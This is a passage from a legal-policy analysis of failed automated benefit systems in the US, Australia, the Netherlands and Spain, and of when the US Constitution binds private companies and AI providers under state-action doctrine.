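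Florida had planned to redesign its notices in the sixth year of a $183 million modernisation project. In *Appellants’ Time-Sensitive Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal*, the state's lawyers, Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026), argued that the costs could exceed $1 billion and that the mainframe would soon retire anyway. On 1 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the ruling (*Order of the Court*, 2026). The state then had until 1 May to send corrected notices to people without coverage or restore their coverage (National Health Law Program, *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case*). In July, Venkatasubban (2026) reported in *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* that the fix had taken only months.

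On 4 November 2026 the appeals court upheld the ruling. *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that the three appeal judges had also found the notices confusing when they questioned the state's lawyers in August. The injunction remains in force (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*).

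Florida's experience is a reason to doubt an agency that says better notices are impossible or ruinously expensive. It does not show that better notices are cheap, since the state also had to keep paying for people's coverage while it rewrote the notices. The remedy came late for most of the people affected, because the mass review had ended in March 2024, nearly two years before the ruling.

### Tennessee, Indiana and the home-care formulas

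Deloitte also led the building of TennCare Connect, the system that has decided eligibility for Tennessee's Medicaid programme since 2019 and cost the state more than $400 million. In August 2024, more than four years after a group of enrollees sued, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the state had broken Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process. He wrote that getting coverage should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The system often put people in the wrong households and failed to load the right data, so it made wrong eligibility decisions.

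In 2024, KFF Health News, a non-profit newsroom, counted 25 states that had hired Deloitte for eligibility systems. A duty on Deloitte could therefore improve decisions in half the states. But each state has its own rules, staff and older databases. In Florida, several of the worst faults were in templates and codes that the state controlled, so a duty on Deloitte alone would probably have missed some of them.

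Indiana handed over more of the work itself, signing a ten-year contract with IBM in 2006 worth about $1.3 billion. IBM replaced much of local case workers' face-to-face work with call centres and scanned documents. When papers went missing or arrived late, applicants could receive a denial for "failure to cooperate". The state cancelled the contract in 2009. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that such denial notices violated due process because they did not list the documents the agency thought were missing.

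Indiana and IBM meanwhile sued each other. Indiana won a net award of about $78 million because IBM had broken its contract with the state, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2019. The money went to the state, not to the people who had lost benefits.

Arkansas and Idaho automated the harder judgement of how much help a disabled person needs at home. From 2016 Arkansas used a formula that sorted people into groups according to a nurse's assessment and gave each group a set number of care hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours a week, although their condition had not improved. Litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes-related problems. A state judge barred the formula in 2018, but on the ground that Arkansas had not properly notified the public before adopting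 it, and the state then replaced it.

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly budget for each person with a developmental disability. The formula was flawed because the state had built it from the few past records that remained after it discarded most as incomplete or unreliable. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge held in 2016 that the resulting budgets were arbitrary enough to violate due process, and in a later settlement the state agreed to develop a new method. Idaho had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, and the families could find the flaw only because the court had the power to compel disclosure.

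### A private insurer's predictions

In all these cases a public agency formally made the decision, but Medicare Advantage insurers, which are publicly funded, make coverage decisions themselves. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, based on the records of past patients. Most of the other systems discussed here apply written rules rather than relying on data.

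Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it stopped paying for nursing-home care when the predicted time ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and does not make coverage decisions. The families put the error rate at 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. This figure is even less reliable than the 93% in Michigan. The families say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal. The same problem affected the reversal rates in *Mathews*.

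In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The claims for breach of contract survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The suit therefore depends on what the company promised, and an insurer that had promised less would be harder to sue in this way. Medicare's rules give patients written notice before nursing-home coverage ends and a fast appeal to an outside reviewer. Congress has thus already imposed a version of the *Goldberg* duties on a publicly funded provider by statute. But because so few patients appeal, it is doubtful how well these duties protect those who are too ill to do so.

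### What went wrong, and what caught it

| System | Main faults | Legal ground | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Silence counted as fraud; averaged wages; no reasons for finding intent | Federal unemployment rules | About two years from launch |
| Florida Medicaid | Unusable notices | Due process | Over two years from the complaint |
| TennCare Connect | Bad data and faulty programming | Medicaid law, due process, disability law | About five years from launch |
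| Indiana and IBM | Missing papers counted as refusal; vague notices | Due process | Over four years from rollout |
| Arkansas home care | Wrongly coded conditions | Public notice of new rules | Over two years from launch |
| Idaho home care | Too little reliable data | Due process | About four years from the complaint |
| nH Predict | Predictions that allegedly overrode doctors | Contract | No final ruling |

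Due process worked best against bad notices, because a judge could read the letter and see what was missing. It worked less directly against wrong data and faulty code, because someone first had to get access to the system's inner workings, usually through a lawsuit. A duty to explain decisions would have helped earlier in some of these cases. If Arkansas had told each person which conditions its formula counted, someone with cerebral palsy might have noticed the error from her own letter.

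Michigan and Indiana both treated a missing reply as proof against the claimant, and explaining the decision afterwards would not have made that inference sound. A better rule would have had a person investigate when no reply came. The post office was also returning some of Michigan's letters, which the agency might have noticed. Michelle Davison, one of the five plaintiffs, phoned the agency to update her address after a notice came back undelivered. The agency never sent her questionnaire again, and she says she learned of the fraud finding when the tax authorities took her refund.

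This record is a limited guide to newer AI. The judge in the MiDAS case called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Florida's mainframe is old. A rule-based system repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position, which makes the mistake easier to prove in a class action and to fix for everyone at once. A language model may treat two identical claimants differently, so a court may have no single faulty rule to strike down.

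However, agencies could have explained these older systems' decisions quite easily. Florida's mainframe calculated the exact figure a claimant needed and then deleted it. Technical opacity was not the obstacle there, so a more capable system would not have helped unless someone had required the state to keep and print the figure.

### The systems for Medicaid work requirements

The next large test begins in January 2027. Under a law Congress passed in July 2025, most states must require many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, study, training or community service. The rule covers people aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, but exempts parents of younger children and the "medically frail", among others. States must check compliance at least every six months. The Congressional Budget Office expects the rule to leave about five million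 more people uninsured by 2034.

States are adapting their eligibility systems to do this, often with the contractors that built them, including Deloitte. The process the law prescribes somewhat resembles MiDAS. The state first looks for proof in data it can already reach, such as payroll records. If it finds none, it sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to show that she complied or is exempt. If she does not, she loses her coverage, so failing to respond counts against her, as it did under MiDAS. Congress did include some protections that Michigan's claimants lacked: the deadline is longer, current enrollees keep their coverage during the 30 days, and nobody is accused of fraud.

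The data are likely to be weakest for the people who most need the software to be accurate. A payroll database will usually cover a warehouse employee, but it may miss a cleaner who is paid in cash, a volunteer at a food bank or someone whose illness makes her exempt. Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal court stopped it the following year. Researchers at Harvard found that over 95% of the people targeted by the requirement already met it or should have been exempt.

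The new work requirement will largely not apply in Florida and Tennessee, the states with the most detailed recent rulings against them, because neither expanded Medicaid. Georgia did not expand Medicaid either, but it is an exception because it already runs its own work requirement, and it falls under the same appeals court as Florida. Elsewhere, a claimant with an unreadable notice can cite the Florida ruling, but a court in Michigan or Ohio does not have to follow it.

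## What did automated welfare systems do in Australia, the Netherlands and Spain?

Individual states run much of American welfare, often on ageing software, but automated systems have also failed elsewhere. Australia's single national benefits agency made the same averaging mistake as Michigan on a far larger scale. Dutch officials ruined families under a repayment rule that the courts upheld for years. Spain's case is milder, and is mostly about whether the public may read the code that decides who gets a discount.

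### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records usually give a total for a year or a period of employment. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the scheme known as Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total evenly across the period.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The tax office records her income for the year as A$20,800. The software divides this by 26 and attributes A$800 of income to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

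If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real rules are more complicated), the invented A$800 would reduce each payment by A$350. Over 13 fortnights, she would appear to owe A$4,550, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging does no harm to someone with a steady wage, but it can produce wrong debts for the many people on benefits who have casual or intermittent work. Murphy (2021), a Federal Court judge, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that ministers and senior officials should have seen this problem. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had evidence of it from the start. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).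 That figure includes small differences, but O'Brien and Chen (2024) add in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* that most of the errors overstated the debt.

Officials had used averaging before, though rarely and often with the recipient's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how Robodebt shifted the work of checking income from compliance officers to recipients. Officers had previously examined the file and could ask employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, the recipient received an income figure and had to disprove it, usually online and sometimes for work done five years earlier. O'Brien and Chen point out that the benefits agency had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. If someone didn't reply, the software treated this as agreement and raised a debt based on her averaged income, which was a bad estimate.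 Michigan's software had treated a failure to reply as fraud. The Australian agency knew that many people wouldn't reply, because about 60% of those in a 2015 pilot had not.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Some of these people had been overpaid, but the debts were still unlawful because averaging alone could not prove them.

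### Why it lasted four years

Australians on benefits already had legal protection. The law required the agency to assess their income for each fortnight, they could appeal to a tribunal, and an ombudsman could investigate complaints.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income might not comply with the legislation. The Department of Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. After the Ombudsman began investigating in early 2017, officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then handed it over with a false assurance that the scheme had been changed to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's statement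 that the scheme was lawful, and both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

In March 2017 the tribunal correctly held that averaging gave too little evidence for a debt, and other decisions also went against the agency. The agency did not appeal. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that an appeal would have moved the case to a higher tier, where the ruling would have become public. A person who appealed could therefore win while the agency kept averaging everyone else's income. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government faced a class action and conceded, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, that averaging could not support her debt.

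The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had colluded to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It knew of several people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-tier rulings on social security, which would have made the 2017 decision much harder to ignore.

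Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom the Robodebt Royal Commission had referred to it (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said it referred neither for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

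### Collectors, consultants and compensation

Public servants devised Robodebt, and private companies mainly helped to collect the money. The government paid three debt-collection firms A$11.6 million in commission between 2015 and 2021. A Parliament of Australia committee heard that the department had sent them 42% of the debts it raised between July 2016 and February 2017. The department had earlier said the share was 10%, and then 20%, for its debts in general. Witnesses told the Senate that some collectors threatened to seize people's assets or wages, which they had no power to do. The collectors' contracts contained service obligations, but O'Brien and Chen conclude that such terms can have very little effect in practice. The government stopped using private collectors for welfare debts in 2023 (Department of Social Services' *Use of debt collectors for social welfare abolished*).

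The Department of Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in early 2017 to help fix the scheme. The firm had nearly finished a critical report when the head of the department decided not to receive it.

The government refunded A$746 million and cancelled the outstanding debts. In 2021 Murphy approved a further A$112 million for the people it had taken money from. He saw little evidence at the time that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and suggested a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents the claimants had never seen. They returned to court alleging misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that officials harmed people by knowingly or recklessly breaking the law.

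In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with another A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, that leaves an average of roughly A$3,500 per person. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove a larger loss. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

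Of the people from whom the government claimed unlawful debts, fewer than a third registered. Compensation depends on people answering a letter, as the original scheme did. One objector told the court that many would not realise they had to register, since the first settlement hadn't required it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a biased method to choose which parents receiving childcare allowance to check, and a ruinous rule to decide how much they had to repay. It pays the allowance in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

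The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk. Foreign parents who live lawfully in the Netherlands can also qualify for the allowance. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

The repayment rule caused more of the harm. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, with the allowance covering €10,000 and the parents paying €2,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their share, a proportionate rule would reclaim a few hundred euros, but the tax authority reclaimed the whole €10,000. It also refused ordinary payment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

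Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment. A fair hearing did little to help families because judges applied the same all-or-nothing rule as officials. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but could not order it. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month.

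The risk model was to blame for only part of this. Some of the worst cases began when officials suspected a private childcare agency of fraud and stopped the allowance for its customers as a group. The tax authority ran the model itself, so the agencies were the only private companies with a significant role in the scandal.

Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2023, when applications closed. By 2025 the Dutch government had accepted more than half of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for larger losses. The number of victims is far higher than early estimates of about 26,000 families, partly because the inquiry and the offer of compensation led people who had not been counted to come forward.

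### The judgment against SyRI

Dutch authorities also used System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law let it draw on many kinds of data, including records of work, fines, property, education and debts. Software compared the records with a risk model, and analysts reviewed the matches before sending reports to the agencies concerned. The Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that was legally private but worked for the state, processed the data. The authorities used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

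Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law, and the District Court of The Hague ruled for them in February 2020. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires an interference with private life to strike a fair balance, and the court could not tell whether SyRI struck one. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt their behaviour. People did not automatically learn that SyRI had produced a report on them, so they could not contest it. The court also saw a danger that SyRI would link people to fraud because they were poor or had a migrant background, and the secrecy made it impossible to check whether this was happening.

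The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended, though the ruling left room for a more open system with better safeguards. The claimants did not have to show that the software had wrongly accused a particular person. Under Robodebt, by contrast, recipients won one appeal after another without stopping the scheme.

### Spain's BOSCO

BOSCO is government-owned software that checks whether Spanish households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. A household applies to an electricity company, which enters the details. BOSCO searches official records, including tax data, and returns an answer. The company passes on the decision but cannot see how BOSCO reached it.

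Civio, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, including some who drew widows' pensions. In 2018, Civio asked for the source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release technical documents but not the code, and two courts agreed that intellectual property and security justified keeping the code secret.

The Supreme Court overruled them in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access. It held that when software helps decide who receives a social benefit, the public has a strong interest in checking that the software follows the law. It found that neither copyright nor a general fear of hackers outweighed that interest.

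Experts with access to the code can find an error that affects thousands of households, but a widow would still need an explanation of her own refusal. The ruling may be weaker against private vendors because, unlike the Spanish state, they have a product to sell and could argue that publishing its code would give it to competitors.

### Did the duties fail, or did nobody enforce them?

These bodies were all public and already had a legal duty to act within their powers and treat people equally. Yet Robodebt lasted more than four years, and the Dutch repayments continued longer. One could conclude that public-law duties achieve little and would achieve even less if imposed on companies.

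The duties still gave the Australian claimants grounds to recover their money and the Dutch groups grounds to end SyRI. A list of scandals will also make the duties look weaker than they are, because it leaves out schemes that government lawyers stopped at the planning stage. Robodebt might have ended in 2014 if officials had followed their lawyers' advice.

A better explanation is that the duties work only when people can see the rule and someone enforces it. SyRI and BOSCO fit this well, since secrecy was the main obstacle in both. Robodebt fits less well. Journalists, welfare groups and the tribunal all understood averaging by early 2017, but claimants still lacked a ruling that bound the agency in every case. The Dutch repayments are harder still to explain this way, because parents knew the rule and had access to a court, and the court enforced the rule against them. Notice and a hearing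 can help show that an official has misapplied a rule, but they do not make a harsh rule fair.

These cases give only modest support for extending the duties to contractors, because private companies did not write the averaging formula, the Dutch repayment rule or BOSCO. A duty on Australia's debt collectors to pause while someone disputed a debt would probably have spared some people a lot of distress, but it would not have removed the debts. PricewaterhouseCoopers is perhaps the more interesting case because it had documented serious faults by mid-2017, more than two years before the scheme ended, but it answered to the department and not to the people whose money the department was taking.

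## When does the US Constitution bind a private company?

Metropolitan Edison, a private electricity company, closed Catherine Jackson's account in 1970 over unpaid bills, then supplied her home in York, Pennsylvania, under another occupant's name. He moved out in August 1971 and nobody paid after that, though Jackson said that no bills came. In October an employee told her that someone had tampered with the meter, which she said she knew nothing about. Four days later the company cut off her electricity without further notice. She sued under Section 1983, arguing that the Constitution entitled her to notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three because the company was not a state actor.

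In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that before Memphis's city utility disconnects customers, it must tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee who can correct it. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house with two sets of meters. The utility sent them two bills a month and cut them off five times in about a year. Mary Craft repeatedly missed work to ask about the second bill but never got a satisfactory explanation. The "final notice" on each bill told the couple to pay or lose service, without mentioning any way to dispute the amount. Applying the *Mathews* test, the Court thought errors fairly likely given the utility's "necessary reliance on computers".

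The cases came out differently because the Memphis utility was a division of the city, while Jackson's was privately owned. The Memphis utility had also dropped its argument that the Constitution did not apply to it. Jackson was a less sympathetic customer than the Crafts, but the Court never decided whether the company had treated her fairly.

The Crafts already had some protection in private law. Tennessee utilities could cut people off only for good cause, and a customer with a genuine dispute could sue for an injunction, damages or a refund. The Court considered these lawsuits a poor substitute for a meeting, because most billing disputes involve too little money to justify hiring a lawyer. Customers of a private utility face the same problem, but the Constitution doesn't give them a right to a meeting.

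### Why Jackson lost

The Court considered separately three features that made Metropolitan Edison resemble a public body, and found each insufficient: Pennsylvania regulated it closely, it had at least a partial monopoly, and it supplied an essential service. Regulation counted only if there was a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the disconnection itself. The state's regulator had let the company's rule on disconnections take effect, but had never considered or ordered it. Monopoly status was not decisive, and the Court observed that doctors, lawyers and grocers also provide essential services.

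Two of the dissents in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, which Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint, are still somewhat persuasive. Justice Douglas argued that the majority should have weighed the company's ties to the state together. Justice Marshall accepted that constitutional limits can threaten diversity and choice in the private sector, but saw little of either to protect when "the private company is the only electric company in town". He also worried that, under the majority's reasoning, the Constitution would not stop a utility from refusing service to Black people.

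An independent provider such as OpenAI has much weaker ties to the state than Metropolitan Edison had. It has competitors, no regulator approves its terms of use, and no law requires it to serve everyone in a given area. Even under Douglas's approach, it would probably not be a state actor.

### The tests

Courts use several overlapping tests to decide whether the state is responsible for what a private party did, and meeting one can be enough. A company can also be a state actor for some of its activities but not others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Religious Charter Schools Remain Unlawful in Oklahoma After Supreme Court Judgment* (2025) explains.

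Under the public function test, the Constitution binds a private company that does something governments have traditionally and exclusively done. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including its streets and sewers, and paid its policeman. Alabama convicted a Jehovah's Witness of trespass for handing out religious literature on the sidewalk without the company's permission. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that a company that runs a town must respect free speech as a city would. Running public elections also meets the test, but very few other activities do.

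The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, free of charge and first-come, first-served. New York City chose a private non-profit to run Manhattan's channels. DeeDee Halleck and a colleague made a film accusing the non-profit of neglecting East Harlem. The non-profit broadcast the film but later suspended them both from its services. The Court held, five to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor, because private groups had run such channels from the start.

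*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) may have tightened an already strict test by requiring that government alone has traditionally performed the function. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case points out that earlier rulings asked whether a function was "traditionally the exclusive prerogative of the State". A state can have the sole right to control a function without always having performed it alone. If it must also have performed the function alone, even party primaries might fail the test.

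Most of the AI services discussed here easily fail the test of being a function traditionally performed only by government. Charities and lawyers have long advised people on benefits, private schools have long taught children, and merchants were using arbitrators centuries ago. Deciding who qualifies for a public benefit is a better candidate, because only the government can award its own money. But contractors have done parts of that work for decades, as IBM did in Indiana.

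Under the compulsion test, the state is responsible for a private decision if it ordered it or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was in effect the state's. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing homes in New York decided that some Medicaid patients needed less care and should move somewhere cheaper. The patients wanted notice and a hearing. The state paid for their care and required doctors to complete a form that scored each patient's needs, but the Court held that the homes were not state actors, because the rules did not oblige them to follow the form and the decisions depended on medical judgement. By this reasoning, a software company that applies a state's formula exactly is easier to treat as a state actor than one whose model makes its own predictions, even though the second company has more power over the result.

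Joint action means that a company and public officials do the harm together. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), an oil supplier told a Virginia court it feared that a customer who owed it money would sell off his property. A court clerk issued an order, and the sheriff froze the property before the customer could respond. The Supreme Court held that the supplier had become a state actor by using the officials' powers to freeze the property.

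Under the entwinement test, courts consider how far public officials run a private body. The association in *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) was formally private, but 84% of its member schools were public, and their officials largely controlled it. The Court held by five votes to four that it was a state actor. Few AI companies have a similar structure, although a school network with mostly public officials on its board might.

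A private party can also become a state actor by taking on a duty that the Constitution places on the state. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a North Carolina prisoner sued the private doctor who treated him under a part-time contract with the prison. The state must provide medical care to prisoners because they cannot go elsewhere for it, and the Court held that the doctor was a state actor when he provided that care. This reasoning applies only if the government had the duty in the first place, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The Constitution does not require a state to offer unemployment benefits or a legal advice line.

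Even a state employee can fall outside the doctrine. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the Court held that a public defender does not act for the state when she represents a client, because her job is to oppose the state. According to *Color of State Law and State Action*, a chapter in a legal treatise, *Dodson* is the only case in which the Court has found no state action by an official carrying out official duties. The ruling could matter if a state pays for an AI lawyer to help people appeal its own agencies' decisions.

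### Why public money is not enough

The Supreme Court held in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) that a private organization does not take on constitutional duties merely because it depends on public money. The case involved a private school in Massachusetts for pupils who had struggled in ordinary public schools. Public money made up between 90% and 99% of its budget. The school dismissed several staff, who argued that it had violated their rights to free speech and due process. The Court compared the school to firms that build roads, bridges or warships, which do not become part of the government just because the government is their main customer. It also found that the state, though it regulated the school in detail, had little to do with the dismissals.

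Government funding alone does not bind a private company to the Constitution. One practical reason is that the Constitution would otherwise govern how most defence contractors, many hospitals and a great many charities treat their own staff. But the rule also means that a state can pay for nearly all of a service without making the provider answerable under the Constitution.

### Charter schools and voucher schools

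Charter Day School in North Carolina received 95% of its money from public sources, about the same share as the school in *Rendell-Baker*. It required girls to wear skirts, and its founder explained that the school's idea of chivalry treated a woman as "a fragile vessel". Girls avoided climbing and football, and worried that boys would look up their skirts during emergency drills. In *Bonnie Peltier v. Charter Day School, Inc* (2022), the Fourth Circuit held by ten votes to six that the school was a state actor and that its rule was unconstitutional sex discrimination. The share of public money cannot explain why this case came out differently from *Rendell-Baker*. North Carolina's constitution obliges the state to provide free schooling, and the majority reasoned that the state had delegated part of that duty to charter schools. In a dissent quoted by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2022), Judge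 Quattlebaum objected that no other federal appeals court had ever found a charter school to be a state actor. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

The school's founder also owned Roger Bacon Academy, a company that hired the staff and ran the school day to day. The same judges held that this company was not a state actor because, as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Private Corporation That Managed Operations of Charter School* explains, it had a contract with the school but none with the state. The company still had to obey Title IX, the federal statute against sex discrimination in education. The distinction seems artificial, since the company did most of the school's work, but it would help a firm that supplies teaching software to a charter school, even if the software does most of the teaching.

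Unbound Academy is in Arizona, where a different appeals court has jurisdiction. UConn Today's *Split Supreme Court Blocks Oklahoma's Catholic Charter School*, by two professors of education law, describes that court's 2010 ruling that an Arizona charter school was not a state actor when it dismissed a teacher. An Unbound pupil could argue that teaching children is different from dismissing a teacher, and the outcome is hard to predict.

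The U.S. Supreme Court came close to settling the question in a dispute over a religious charter school. Oklahoma's charter board approved St. Isidore, an online Catholic school, and the state's attorney general sued to stop it. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held in *Drummond v. Oklahoma Statewide Virtual Charter School Board* (2024) that charter schools are public schools and state actors, and so cannot teach a religion as true. On 22 May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court divided 4–4, with Justice Barrett not taking part. The tie left the Oklahoma ruling in place but set no precedent elsewhere, and the National Constitution Center expected religious groups to try again.

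During the case, Oklahoma and the federal government argued against using the usual tests and preferred the one from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). In *Lebron*, the Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government itself because Congress had created it by a special law for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Most charter schools would fail this test, since private groups usually set them up and choose their boards. The two professors suggest that states could rewrite their charter laws so that the schools pass. A state could therefore ensure that pupils in AI-run charter schools keep their constitutional rights without waiting for the Supreme Court.

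Schools that take vouchers are easier to classify, because it is hard to argue that the state has delegated its duty to them. The Oklahoma court distinguished St. Isidore from an earlier scholarship programme for disabled children, in which the state paid parents and the parents chose a private school. That case was about religious funding, but the same reasoning applies here. A Texas family that uses a voucher at an Alpha campus probably has no constitutional protection against the school, although the Constitution does apply when a Houston public school uses the same company's software.

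The difference between public and private schools matters most for discipline. The Constitution requires a public school, but not a private one, to tell a pupil what she is accused of and hear her side before suspending her. The difference matters less for academic decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978) that a public medical school could dismiss a student for poor performance without a formal hearing. If software wrongly holds a child back, the Constitution may therefore offer little help even in a public school.

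### Arbitration

Private arbitration is generally not state action, even though an arbitrator does much the same job as a judge. The parties have agreed to it, at least formally, and governments have never been the only ones to settle disputes. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), a warehouse threatened to sell an evicted woman's belongings to cover its storage charges, as New York law permitted. The Supreme Court found no state action, partly because people have many private ways to resolve a dispute over a debt.

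A party that loses in arbitration might argue that the state becomes involved when a judge enforces the award. This argument relies on *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce agreements between homeowners to keep Black families out. Later courts have seldom applied *Shelley* outside racial discrimination, because otherwise almost any contract would become a constitutional matter once someone sued on it. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in an arbitration case, *Davis v. Prudential Securities* (1995).

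The Federal Arbitration Act still secures a minimum of process by letting the losing party ask a court, generally within three months, to set an award aside on narrow grounds. These include corruption or fraud, an evidently partial arbitrator, and an arbitrator who exceeded his powers or unreasonably refused to postpone a hearing or consider important evidence. The Act thus protects two of the *Goldberg* requirements, an impartial decider and some chance to be heard. Arbitrators need not give reasons unless the parties' agreement or chosen rules require them, and the Act contains no rule against discrimination.

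Suppose a builder submits a soil report to the AAA's AI Arbitrator, the software leaves the report out of its summary of the case, and the human arbitrator never opens it. The builder could argue that the arbitrator refused to consider important evidence. The other party would reply that the builder had a chance to correct the summary. It is unclear who would win.

Constitutional duties are more likely to apply where the law forces people into arbitration. In 1970 New York's highest court considered a statute that required hospitals and unions to arbitrate their disputes. It held that due process required courts to review the resulting awards more closely than awards from voluntary arbitration. If a state sent all its small claims to an AI arbitrator, courts would probably have to review those awards with similar care.

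### The case for the doctrine, and against it

The Fourteenth Amendment's prohibitions begin with the words "No State shall". The majority in *Halleck* also argued that the state-action doctrine "protects a robust sphere of individual liberty". A newspaper can refuse letters it dislikes, and a church can choose its members by their beliefs, but a city can do neither. The same concern applies to AI companies. If a court gave users a right to reasons by making OpenAI a state actor for all its activities, the First Amendment would also bind the company and might prevent it from refusing to write lawful but hateful propaganda.

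The other main defence is federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport, holding that the Fourteenth Amendment did not let Congress regulate private conduct in this way. Many states then allowed such discrimination for decades, and Congress prohibited much of it nationally only in 1964, using its power over interstate commerce. This history counts against relying on states to fill the gap. It also supports the argument in *State Action Doctrine* that legislatures can control private parties by statute.

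Critics have long complained that the doctrine is incoherent. Howard (2018), in *Rethinking State Inaction*, notes that scholars call the line between public and private action "arbitrary" and that courts admit it is hard to draw. The narrow votes in *Halleck* and *Brentwood* support this criticism. But many cases are easy, and most claims against a chatbot company would be too.

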